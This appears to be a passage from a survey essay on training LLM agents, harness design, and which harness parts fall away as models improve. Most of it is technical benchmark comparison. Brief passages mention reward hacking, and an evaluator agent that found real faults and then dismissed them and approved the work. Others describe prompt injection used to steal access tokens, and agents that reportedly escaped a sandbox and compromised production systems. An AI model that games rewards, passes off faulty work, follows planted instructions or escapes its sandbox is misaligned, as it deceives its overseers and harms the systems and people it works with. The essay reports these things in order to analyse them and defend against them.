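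When a model learns from outcomes, nobody has to say which steps were good. If attempts that start with a rehearsal on a few customers succeed more often, the model will rehearse more often, even if no programmer thought of it. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to imitate complete examples. Sang and colleagues point out that for work like writing a research report, people would have to record every search and revision, which is too expensive on a large scale. A model that learns from outcomes can also find strategies that no human example contains.

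This training teaches the model habits, such as finding out why a new system rejects certain records. The model can't learn beforehand that a particular company stores discounts as negative invoice lines, so it would still have to discover that on Friday afternoon and change its plan.

### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the model makes 299 good decisions in a migration and then one bad one, training discourages all 300. Good decisions should turn up more often in successful attempts, so these misplaced penalties eventually average out, but this takes longer as tasks get longer. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same action can lead to different final rewards depending on what happens after it, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

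Success can also be too rare to learn from. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will get both successes and failures in 57% of groups of eight, but one that succeeds 1% of the time will do so in only 8%. So this kind of training works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally. *LexiHorizon* (2026) notes that in web research, a limited context budget can end a run before the agent has collected enough evidence to answer, so the run receives no final reward.

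According to *KLong* (2026), training on complete attempts from the start is infeasible because a full task can take more than 12 hours. The paper instead starts with a short time limit and lengthens it in stages. The rewards must also be correct. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists two common ways they go wrong: crashes in the software environment and reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the job.

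GiGPO, one partial remedy for the problem of credit, also compares different actions the model took from the same situation. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found that GiGPO beat GRPO on simulated household tasks with every model and harness they tried, as long as the tests used the same kinds of task and the same tools as the training.

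### Research and computer use

Commercial research agents have moved from fixed pipelines to trained models, but their makers haven't published comparisons of the two on the same base model. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) report some of the best controlled figures in *Memory as Action*, which tested agents on questions that require several searches. Without training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B averaged 42.1% on five benchmarks, and 42.6% when a hand-built summarizer managed its context. A version trained to search averaged 53.5%, while an untrained Qwen model about 16 times its size averaged 50.0%.

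The setup of this comparison favors training. The hand-built methods managed the context but didn't plan the research, so the trained agent wasn't tested against a well-designed research pipeline. The questions also suited training because they had short answers that a program or another model could check. Sang and colleagues warn that rewards are much harder to define for an open-ended report, whose value may lie in its insight. They also warn that rewarding outcomes on the noisy open web may teach a model to rely on spurious connections.

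For computer use, *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, because it tests a hand-built pipeline and training separately and together on the same models. The agents had to complete tasks on websites, such as finding a product that met several conditions. In the pipeline, a planner keeps the plan and sets the next subgoal, an actor turns that subgoal into clicks and typing, and a memory manager supplies material from earlier successful runs. The training used GRPO on 320 tasks from four websites, with a larger model judging the attempts. When the two approaches were combined, only the planner was trained.

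| Setup | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Hand-built pipeline, no training | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Training, no pipeline | 21.1% | 26.1% |
| Pipeline with a trained planner | 24.0% | 35.1% |

Training helped the smaller model much more than the pipeline did, while the larger model gained about equally from each. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B reached 35.2% with the pipeline and 30.3% with training. This may be because a pipeline with a planner only helps a model that can already plan reasonably well. For the 7B model, using both gave a smaller gain than the sum of their separate gains, so the pipeline and the training seem to have supplied partly the same ability.

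The pipeline had advantages besides its division of labor. It used several model calls for each step, and its memory came from successful runs on the same four websites used in training. The improvement was also much larger on those websites, where the 7B model's average success rate rose from about 12% to 51% with the pipeline and training combined. On the five other groups of tasks, it rose only from about 13% to 22.5%. The trained 7B system came close to Claude 4 and beat GPT-4o, but the comparison shows little, because those models worked alone from screenshots, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that complete commercial agents do much better.

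Enlarging the planner alone brought most of the gain that came from enlarging all three parts of the pipeline, and enlarging the memory manager alone brought the smallest gain of the three. A programmer had created the planner's role, but how well it planned still depended on the model in that role.

### Learning what to keep

*Memory as Action* introduces MemAct, a system in which the model manages its own context. Each step in the history is numbered, and at any point the model can list the numbers of steps to delete and write a note to replace them. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, −0.1 for exceeding the limit of 20,000 tokens or 40 steps, and 0 for anything else. Good notes earn no separate reward, so the model has to learn from the final result which deletions were wise.

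The fairest comparison is with Search-R1, the trained search agent described above, which had the same kind of training on the same data but couldn't edit its context. On single questions, MemAct scored 53.7% and Search-R1 53.5%. When the agent had to answer several questions in one run, MemAct averaged 59.1% and Search-R1 51.4%. With eight questions, MemAct led by 15 points (54.3% to 39.3%), although the training tasks had never contained more than three. MemAct also used less than half as many tokens.

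Hand-built memory did surprisingly well here. With eight questions, the untrained base model with a summarizer scored 47.1%, higher than Search-R1. A simple harness feature therefore helped more than training that let the context fill up. MEM1, another system with learned memory, compresses its context at every step and scored only 29.3%. The most useful missing comparison is Search-R1 with a hand-built summarizer, which would show how much of MemAct's lead comes from learning to manage memory rather than from a shorter context.

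When the harness forced MemAct to update its memory every five turns, its average fell only from 59.1% to 58.2%, which could easily be chance. A counter in the harness can therefore time memory updates nearly as well as the trained model can. The model still decided what to delete and what to write down.

Training did change the model's behavior in ways that nobody specified. The 14B version learned to remove about two records at a time during its research and about six once it had finished a question, while a 7B version removed about six each time. But the model first learned memory management from examples. Even strong models tended to ignore the editing tool or call it over and over, so the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 produce the examples, using reminders that grew stricter as the context filled. They removed the reminders before training the smaller models on the successful runs.

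Deciding what to keep is harder when later needs are unknown. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called UMA that reads a long text in pieces and edits a bank of notes before it sees any questions. The reward for its note-taking depends mainly on how many questions it later answers correctly from those notes and the original text. They removed the note-taking and the training separately, then together, and measured the average score on 13 benchmarks.

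| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| No note-taking phase | 42.2 | 62.6 |
| Note-taking phase | 59.7 | 75.9 |

As with the web agents, the hand-designed structure and the training each helped, and the combination did best. The untrained version with notes scored about the same as A-MEM, a hand-built memory system that got 58.8.

The same tests included MemAgent, an earlier system with learned memory that normally knows the question when it summarizes a text. It averaged 48.3, but only 29.6 when it had to summarize without knowing the question. Its designers hadn't built it for that, so the test is a hard one, but the drop illustrates how much easier it is to take good notes for a known purpose.

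Hand-built search also did well at finding particular facts. A standard system that retrieved the 20 best-matching passages beat UMA on four of the seven benchmarks for this skill. UMA's lead was largest where the agent had to learn from many earlier examples how to classify new ones. On one such benchmark, UMA scored 75 and the retrieval system scored 14.

### Learning to divide and delegate

Developers can also train a model to direct other models. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains only an orchestrator and leaves the models that do the subtasks unchanged. The orchestrator sets a milestone, divides it into subtasks, assigns each one to a suitable model and reads the results before setting the next milestone. Each new milestone can therefore take account of what the agents have just found, unlike a plan written before the work begins.

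To estimate which decisions made a run succeed or fail, the training method goes back to a decision in a finished run, keeps everything before it, replaces one milestone or plan, and runs the rest again. If most runs that follow one plan succeed and most that follow another fail, the plan probably explains the difference. This requires many extra runs, which would take a great deal of compute for tasks that last for hours.

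The trained orchestrator beat the strongest competing method on each of seven benchmarks, but by only 0.7 to 3.8 points. Some of these tested mathematics, where one good model may hardly need an orchestrator. The results therefore show that a model can learn to divide work somewhat better than existing methods do, but they are weak evidence about jobs that last for days.

A single agent can also learn to divide its own work. *Remember When It Matters* describes Context-Folding, a method in which an agent opens a branch for a subtask and replaces the branch with a short summary when the subtask is finished. Training rewards the agent for dividing the task and managing its context well. Each branch can stay short, as full absorption requires, but the model decides where each one begins and ends.

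### Persistence without judgment

Training can also teach a model to keep trying after something fails. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained with different horizon settings, from 4K to 16K. The 4K version gave up too easily, while the 16K version persisted most on tasks that required recovering from errors.

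But the training that taught the 16K version to keep going hadn't taught it when to stop, and this did harm on some tasks. On one, the 8K version succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 steps on average, while the 16K version succeeded in three and took 23. On another, the 16K version often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the script while trying to fix it. Eight attempts per task is a small sample, but successful runs also got longer overall.

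A written instruction to stop may not fully override this tendency to keep working, because the tendency is in the weights. A harness can still stop the model, for example by ending the run as soon as an independent test passes.

### Training inside a particular harness

Models learn these skills by practicing in a harness, and what they learn depends on the harness. *LexiHorizon*, for example, keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions in the context during training but keeps only the most recent tool results in full. An agent trained this way learns to search with a hand-built form of memory already in place.

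*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effect of training depends on the harness. Polar is software that can train a model inside an existing harness without changing the harness. A proxy passes messages between the harness and the model and records exactly what the model wrote. If the harness compacts the context or starts a second agent, Polar treats what follows as a separate sequence, because the model no longer sees the earlier text.

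The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B in four coding harnesses, starting from the same weights and using the same 293 tasks each time. They then tested each trained version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness used to train it.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
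| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The model could clearly repair software before its training in Codex, since it fixed more than a third of the bugs when it ran in Qwen Code, its own maker's harness. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the 22.6-point jump in Codex to that harness's unfamiliar tools, context handling and way of submitting work. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from learning to operate Codex rather than from learning to plan or recover. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training.

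Polar's results don't show whether skills learned in one harness carry over to another. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses and then trying it in a fifth. Two versions of the training raised the success rate in the four familiar harnesses by about 0.5 and 0.8 points. In the new harness, the changes were indistinguishable from zero, at −0.03 and +0.13 points. Switching between the familiar harnesses changed the success rate by up to seven points. It also changed how often the model searched, edited or ran tests much more than the training did, which had little effect.

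This isn't strong evidence that skills fail to transfer, because the model improved so little in the first place. It solved only about 6% of the tasks, and most of its training reused a fixed set of old runs instead of new runs the model generated as it improved.

Results for larger models are mixed. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex, although we would expect it to if practice tied a model closely to one product. Le and colleagues report that Moonshot varied the harness while training Kimi K3, but Kimi still depended on one harness more consistently than any other model in Li and colleagues' tests. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to say why.

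### When the tools change

Kim and colleagues examined what happens when the tools change after training. They trained small Qwen models on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks in three harnesses. The minimal harness gave a one-line description of each tool and the plain result of each action. The second also listed the actions possible at each moment. The richest added full tool descriptions and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

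They then changed the form of the commands but not what the commands did. In training, the agent used a tool called Go to move to a drawer. In the test, it had to use a tool called ReceptacleControl with "navigate_to" as the action. The prompt explained the new tools, so an agent that had learned the task in a general way should still have been able to do it.

After this change, the 7B model trained with GRPO in the minimal harness completed 2.7% of the tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model before training. With GiGPO, the better training method, the model trained in the minimal harness fell 48 percentage points, and the one trained in the richest harness fell 17, from 86.9% to 69.6%. Agents trained in the minimal harness often invented commands such as GoToLocation, which existed in neither set of tools. More than 80% of their commands had an invalid format.

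So the model trained with the minimal harness learned to repeat particular commands rather than a more general skill that could make up for the missing help. Adding a better harness after training recovered little of the benefit. With it, the 7B model trained with GRPO still scored more than 20 points below one trained with the better harness from the start. Brief further training closed part of this gap for the smaller model.

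The models had at most seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a stronger model might read and follow the new instructions. The simulator also supplied the list of possible actions, whereas no program could list every sensible next step in the billing job. The result is still a useful warning for companies that train small models for one routine job, because renaming a few tools could undo the benefit.

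### Training both sides

If model and harness depend on each other, developers can improve them together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9B Qwen model that repaired software. While the 9B model trained, a stronger model read its failed runs and wrote "skills", short explanations of when a repair strategy applies and why. Another strong model wrote new tools and "hooks", which are automatic checks and reminders.

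Training with the skills raised the average score on three benchmarks from 35.3% to 38.3%, even though the model no longer had them in the test. Skills that nearly gave away the answer instead lowered the score to 32.7%. With those skills, the model succeeded more often in training but could skip much of the work of finding the faulty code, which it had to do without help in the test.

The tools and hooks remained necessary. The next table gives average scores for two versions of the model, with and without the new tools. Both had trained with skills, but only one had practiced with the tools.

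| Model's training | Minimal harness | New tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new tools | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| With the new tools | 39.1% | 44.9% |

In the minimal harness, the two models performed almost equally well. The tools added 3.2 points for the model trained without them and 5.7 for the model trained with them. The extra 2.5 points appear only when the model trained with the tools can use them, so they can't be credited to the model or the tools alone. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

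One of the hooks shows that training can also weaken a useful habit. As training went on, the model ran fewer tests of its own repairs, although it had a testing tool and received reminders. The stronger model responded by changing the tool that prepared the finished repair so that it ran the relevant tests automatically. This moved testing from the model to the harness, but the model still had to interpret a failed test and correct the code.

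In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained the harness and left the main model unchanged. Their harness contains a small language model with two jobs. Before each step, it selects which parts of the history the main model receives in full, in shortened form or not at all, and it puts unresolved problems at the top. When the main model proposes an action, the small model can accept or reject it, but a rejection must include evidence from the run and an alternative. The complete history stays in storage, so a bad summary doesn't erase any of it. The small model was trained to do both jobs by imitating selected examples rather than through rewards for whole tasks.

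The evidence that HarnessBridge saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it helps models solve more tasks. With Qwen3.5-35B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it had a success rate of 33.7%, compared with 30.3% for Terminus 2, a hand-built harness, and used about half as many tokens. The gain in success rate amounts to only three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it did slightly worse than Terminus 2, at 60.2% against 61.6%, with 23% fewer tokens. It also worked with models not used in its training. GPT-5.4 solved the same share of tasks with about a tenth of the input tokens, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved slightly more with about a quarter fewer.

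HarnessBridge uses a separate model to judge what to remember and which actions make sense. That judgment is outside the main model but still in learned weights, so nobody can read or edit it as they could a list of requirements, and it doesn't fit a simple division between functions in the weights and functions outside the model. MemAct trains similar judgment about memory into the main model, although a counter in the harness can trigger it. It is more informative to ask, for each function, whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it, and which component applies it during the work.

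Tests that remove part of a harness are also harder to interpret when the model was trained with that part. If a billing agent had always trained with a tool that compared the totals, taking the tool away would probably lower the agent's performance. The drop wouldn't show that a model can't learn to compare totals, because this one would never have had a reason to learn. A fair test would train a second version without the tool and see whether it learned to make the comparison itself.

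## Which harness parts fall away as models improve

When developers put a new model into an old harness, they can find out which parts only made up for the old model's faults. Companies do this every few months but seldom publish what they find. Anthropic has published one such account, covering three of its models.

### One harness and three models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to hurry as its context window filled, which developers called "context anxiety", so Anthropic used context resets to counter it. Anthropic called the resets "dead weight" after finding that Claude Opus 4.5 did not hurry in the same harness.

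Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes the next version, which dropped the resets and ran as one continuous session with compaction. Its developer, Prithvi Rajasekaran, divided the work among three agents. One of them, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious but leave out technical details, because a wrong detail would affect everything built on it.

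A generator then wrote the software in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agent agreed on what would count as finished, and for the third sprint of one project they settled on 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it on functionality, design, code quality and how much of the product had actually been built. If any grade fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

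At first, the evaluator would find real faults, then dismiss them as unimportant and approve the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its instructions wherever its judgment seemed wrong, so the finished evaluator reflected a good deal of one person's judgment.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by having each use Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked about right, but its game did not work because the characters did not respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a wall blocked the way through one level. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

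To make the harness cheaper, Rajasekaran first cut it back drastically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6, and with this model Rajasekaran could remove the sprints. The planner stayed, because without it the generator started building at once and attempted too little. The evaluator also stayed, but now checked the work only after the generator had finished. It wasted money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but was still useful on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

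The simplified harness then built a browser-based music production program in about four hours, at a cost of $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

This is weak evidence about what each part contributed. Anthropic describes one run of each setup in the first comparison, and Rajasekaran, who built the harness, judged both. Nobody gave the single agent 20 times the budget to make further attempts. The two versions of the harness also built different programs with different models, and Anthropic reports no run of Opus 4.6 with the sprints left in. Still, Rajasekaran wanted good results and had no reason to remove anything that clearly helped.

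### Similar histories elsewhere

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, saw the same behavior in September 2025. According to its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model consistently underestimated how much of its context window was left. A reminder at the start of the prompt did not stop it from finishing early, so Cognition added another at the end. Cognition found that it worked better to turn on a context window of a million tokens and use only 200,000 of them, so that the model never seemed to be near the limit.

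Cognition had not noticed this behavior in earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 was better than those models in most respects and raised Devin's planning performance by 18%, but it needed a workaround that they did not. So harnesses do not always shrink as models improve. The resets, like many other helpful harness features, only let the model use ability it already had.

Cognition also tried to remove Devin's memory system too soon. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself without prompting, so Cognition tested whether these notes could replace the system. Performance fell because the notes left out details the model needed later, sometimes including parts of the task.

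A third history comes from mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a system that Liu helped build for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A main agent gave small problems to three to nine workers, and a verifier with a fresh context checked each proof. Accepted results went into a shared graph that recorded which facts depended on which. The main agent could also consult a stronger model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

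When GPT-6 Astra came out, the team rebuilt Danus as Pharos. They removed the consultant and gave the workers larger pieces of work, so each fact took one to two hours instead of about ten minutes. They kept the graph and the verifier, and added a board where the main agent records possible lines of attack and the state of each. Liu reports, without giving figures, that Danus had held stronger models back. Small pieces had helped a weaker model do each step, but a stronger model could do more at a time than Danus allowed.

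Pharos still seems to help GPT-6 Astra. The model's Pro version failed to find an algebraic proof of a known result in geometry, even after many rounds of guidance from mathematicians in the chat interface. Pharos found one in just under 20 hours without guidance. It had seven workers, so some of the difference may come from more computation.

### What tends to go and what stays

Resets and forced decomposition are the clearest examples of parts that developers drop. Both compensate for a model's weakness, so they are no longer needed once that weakness disappears. Developers often drop detailed step-by-step instructions too. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that improvements tuned to one model often help newer models less, and sometimes make them worse.

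The repair of badly formatted output probably falls away too. Kimi K3 needed it more than GPT-6 Astra did, although this evidence comes from comparing models, not from following one harness over time.

Anthropic claims that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do. This fits the sprints well but is too broad, because a harness needs durable storage however capable the model is. The model retains nothing between calls, and the computer it runs on can crash. In the first version of its Managed Agents service, Anthropic kept the session's history in the same container as everything else, so the history was lost if the container failed. Moving the history out of the container solved this for weak and strong models alike.

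Protecting credentials, by contrast, becomes more necessary as the model improves. In that first version, code written by Claude ran alongside the access tokens for other services. An attacker could plant instructions in a file or web page, and if Claude followed them, it could read the tokens and hand them over. One remedy is to give each token very few permissions, but this relies on a guess about how little Claude could do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less reliable as Claude improves. Anthropic instead moved the tokens where that code can't reach them. Tokens for outside tools are kept in a vault, and a separate program fetches them and makes the call for Claude.

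The same applies to permissions and sandboxes. Red Hat distinguishes where an agent runs from what it may access. A company might reasonably forbid its billing agent to email customers before Tuesday even if the agent wrote excellent emails, because the rule depends on what the company has authorized, not on what the model can do.

Agents need a sandbox whatever the model's ability, but a more capable model needs a stronger one, so a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. In *Agent harness engineering*, Shaket (2026) recalls that in July, agents under evaluation at a leading AI lab escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

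It is less clear whether independent checks will fall away as models improve. Rajasekaran's evaluator became unnecessary for easy work, which suggests that checks, too, make up for a model's weakness. But checks also give other people a reason to trust the result, which is why companies have auditors examine the accounts of competent accountants. The billing company would want to compare Friday's and Tuesday's balances even if its agent almost never made mistakes, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether this run had gone well.

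Stronger models can also make checking more important, because they produce more work than people can read, and the errors that remain are harder to find. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong in a draft number theory proof. OSVerify, a harness in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests each of them, then found an error while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a single case, and Liu is an author of the proof and works with the people who built OSVerify, but it suggests that how a check is organized can matter more than using the newest model.

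The harness parts that remain useful as models improve mostly preserve the work, restrict what the agent can do or test the result. They don't determine what it does next. The sprints came closer to giving that direction, since they set how much the generator attempted at once, and Opus 4.6 managed without them.

### Harnesses that models write

So far people have designed the harness, but models can do this too. In the best-known example, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 started with a harness whose only tool was for typing commands. It attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent, also running on GPT-5.4, read the records and explained why each attempt had succeeded or failed. A third used these explanations to edit the harness, and had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. After the next round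 of attempts, the software reversed the edits that hadn't worked.

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9%. To see where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues put one new component at a time into the original harness. The memory file, which held 12 lessons from earlier attempts, raised the score to 75.3%, and the new tools raised it to 73.0%. The rewritten general instructions lowered it to 67.4%.

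The model predicted about half of the tasks that edits improved, but only one in nine of those that edits made worse. The components also interfered with each other. On the 30 hardest tasks, the memory file alone scored 63.3% and the complete harness 53.3%, partly because several components prompted the agent to repeat the same checks. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a safer procedure, which accepts an edit only after testing it for new failures on tasks that the model didn't use to write it.

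A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues improved the harness on the same 89 tasks that they used to measure it, and reported the best of the ten rounds. The finished harness also raised other models' scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but they measured those gains on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which they had not used to improve the harness, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more bugs fixed out of 500, though the harness used 12% fewer tokens.

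Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the same method more strictly. They let three models improve the harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used another 10 to choose the best version, and measured it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after.

They also tested whether repeated attempts would have been a better use of the same effort. Without tests to guide the models, the average rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when a model made five attempts in the original harness and picked the best. It was 67.4% after five rewrites of the harness. With tests, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 82.0% of tasks in the unchanged harness and on 79.0% while the harness was changing. Their version of the rewriting method had fewer rounds than the original, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain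 of a few points. But much of the apparent benefit of rewriting the harness on this benchmark probably comes from trying again, or from fitting the harness to particular tasks.

Long games gave a very different result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. Agents score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions and let it change its harness while it played. The table shows average scores out of 100 over 25 games.

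| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, instructions and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Among other things, the agents wrote a tool that shows what changed between two pictures of the game. On five games from *EdgeBench*, similar changes raised Opus 4.8's average score from 48.3 to 54.7. Each harness was adapted to one game, and the experiment doesn't show that it would help with another.

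Adapting the harness during the job also helps with problems that nobody foresaw. An agent that finds the negative discounts on Friday can write a short program to check every later batch for them. The program will run on Saturday even if no later agent has a record of why it exists. The check is in code that a person can read, outside the model's weights, but a model identified the need for it and wrote it.

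In other studies, too, recorded lessons and tools are the most useful additions, and rules that force the agent to behave in a certain way usually help less. In *Harness^2* (2026), a self-improving harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a set of coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the written skills lowered the score by 5.3 points, compared with only 1.5 for removing the prompt changes.

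*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found much the same with two small models. For the nine-billion-parameter model, removing the checkpoint, the exit check or the hard blocks made no measurable difference, but removing the file of lessons clearly lowered the score. The four-billion-parameter model did need its exit check on new tasks, where removing it cut the share of runs that delivered a result from 88% to 73%. These results are consistent with enforcement mainly helping a model that can't yet tell when it has finished.

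Harnesses written by models complicate the case for full absorption. If a model has to study hundreds of runs before the harness is good enough for short calls, the long work has only moved to an earlier stage. That might be worthwhile if the harness then worked for many different jobs, but the Terminal-Bench results give little reason to expect this yet. If the model rewrites the harness during the job, it is doing the replanning itself.

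### Shrinking or moving

Engineers draw two different conclusions from these histories. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep absorbing the harness's functions into their weights, and that engineers then delete those parts of the harness. Rajasekaran believes that the range of useful harnesses moves rather than shrinks, because better models make harder tasks feasible, and those tasks need new kinds of support. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them.

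Both views can be right, because the first fits a task that stays the same and the second fits the hardest task that people attempt. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, which stay the same, Opus 4.8 gained 18 points from being able to write its own tools and instructions as well as its memory. The developers of the harness that Wang and colleagues started from report that the newer Claude Opus 5 achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with changes to memory alone, so new tools could not have raised its scores. The second view fits Pharos. Its developers removed the consultant that GPT-5.5 had needed, but added the board of possible approaches, limits on computing and a longer process for writing papers because the system was now attempting harder problems.

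Measurements of how much harnesses help models of different strength don't settle whether stronger models need them less, because the weakest model doesn't always gain the most. When Lin and colleagues moved their harness to other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite started lowest, at 36.5%, and gained 5.1 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash started at 51.7% and gained 10.1. This would fit Rajasekaran's experience that support helps most at the edge of a model's ability, but the two gains differ by only four or five tasks.

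Better evidence would require keeping the old harness and the old tasks whenever a new model comes out, which few people do. In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 software projects and 57 publications on coding harnesses. Almost the only proper measurement Zaninotto found compared eight harnesses running the same model on 25 tasks, of which the best harness solved 22 and the worst 17.

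McAteer expects the harness that remains to serve human attention rather than the model. It would decide what to show people and when to interrupt them, which someone needs when they have 71 hours of agent work to review in a day. A better model could help choose what to show, but it would not give the reviewer more time.

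## The economics of moving these functions into the model

Reviewers' time, programmers' work on a harness and the computing used for training all cost money. What companies choose to pay for will help decide whether the model, the harness or people handle planning, memory and recovery. Two well-known texts from before language models could do long tasks contain conflicting predictions about this.

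### Why tools might turn into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Such a "tool" takes no action itself, so a person can reject any bad suggestion. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to systems that act.

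One is that people slow things down. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share H of the time a job takes, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (H + (1 − H)/k)

Suppose an agent works on a job for nine hours and a person checks it for one. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, and more than half of that is checking. However fast the agent gets, the job can't take less than an hour. Each increase in the agent's speed therefore raises the relative gain from removing the person. Gwern thinks companies will eventually accept an AI that is worse in some other way to avoid the delay.

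People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. Later, even weaker players helped by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which data to learn from. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that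 the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing to train.

A reader who worked in high-frequency trading replied that trading programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but their owners strictly limit what they can do. Systems can fall anywhere between only giving advice and acting without restrictions. Another critic argued that most of an AI's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict existing data, so an agent could be a thin layer on top of a tool.

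The economic argument has held up well. In August 2026, Claude Code stopped asking for approval of each command by default, and some OpenAI employees get through days' worth of agent work in one day. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also explains that AI companies build agents because users want them, even though its writers fear the result. But companies have kept the limits the trader described, such as sandboxes and permissions.

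Evidence on the intelligence argument is mixed. Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. If so, training should raise a model's average score but not its best score over several attempts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, reports that both scores rose as its coding model trained. Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra practice at predicting code, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The better a version had become at prediction, the higher its later rewards. Learning from action seems to add something, but it depends heavily on what the model has already learned from static data.

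### Services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody needs a single, all-purpose agent. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. Meeting a general demand for new services does require the ability to develop them, but development is a series of tasks, including design, testing and deployment, that AI can gradually take over. A self-improving agent would need the same functions, hidden inside one system. Separate components are easier to test and reuse, and independent systems can check each other's work.

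Critics objected that developing so many separate systems would be expensive. Drexler replied that they were imagining a universal system that someone then has to divide, whereas engineers build systems from components they already have. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines vision, planning and speech. Cars can also pool their experience. If N cars send theirs to one training center, they gather it N times as fast as a single car would, and each bears 1/N of some costs.

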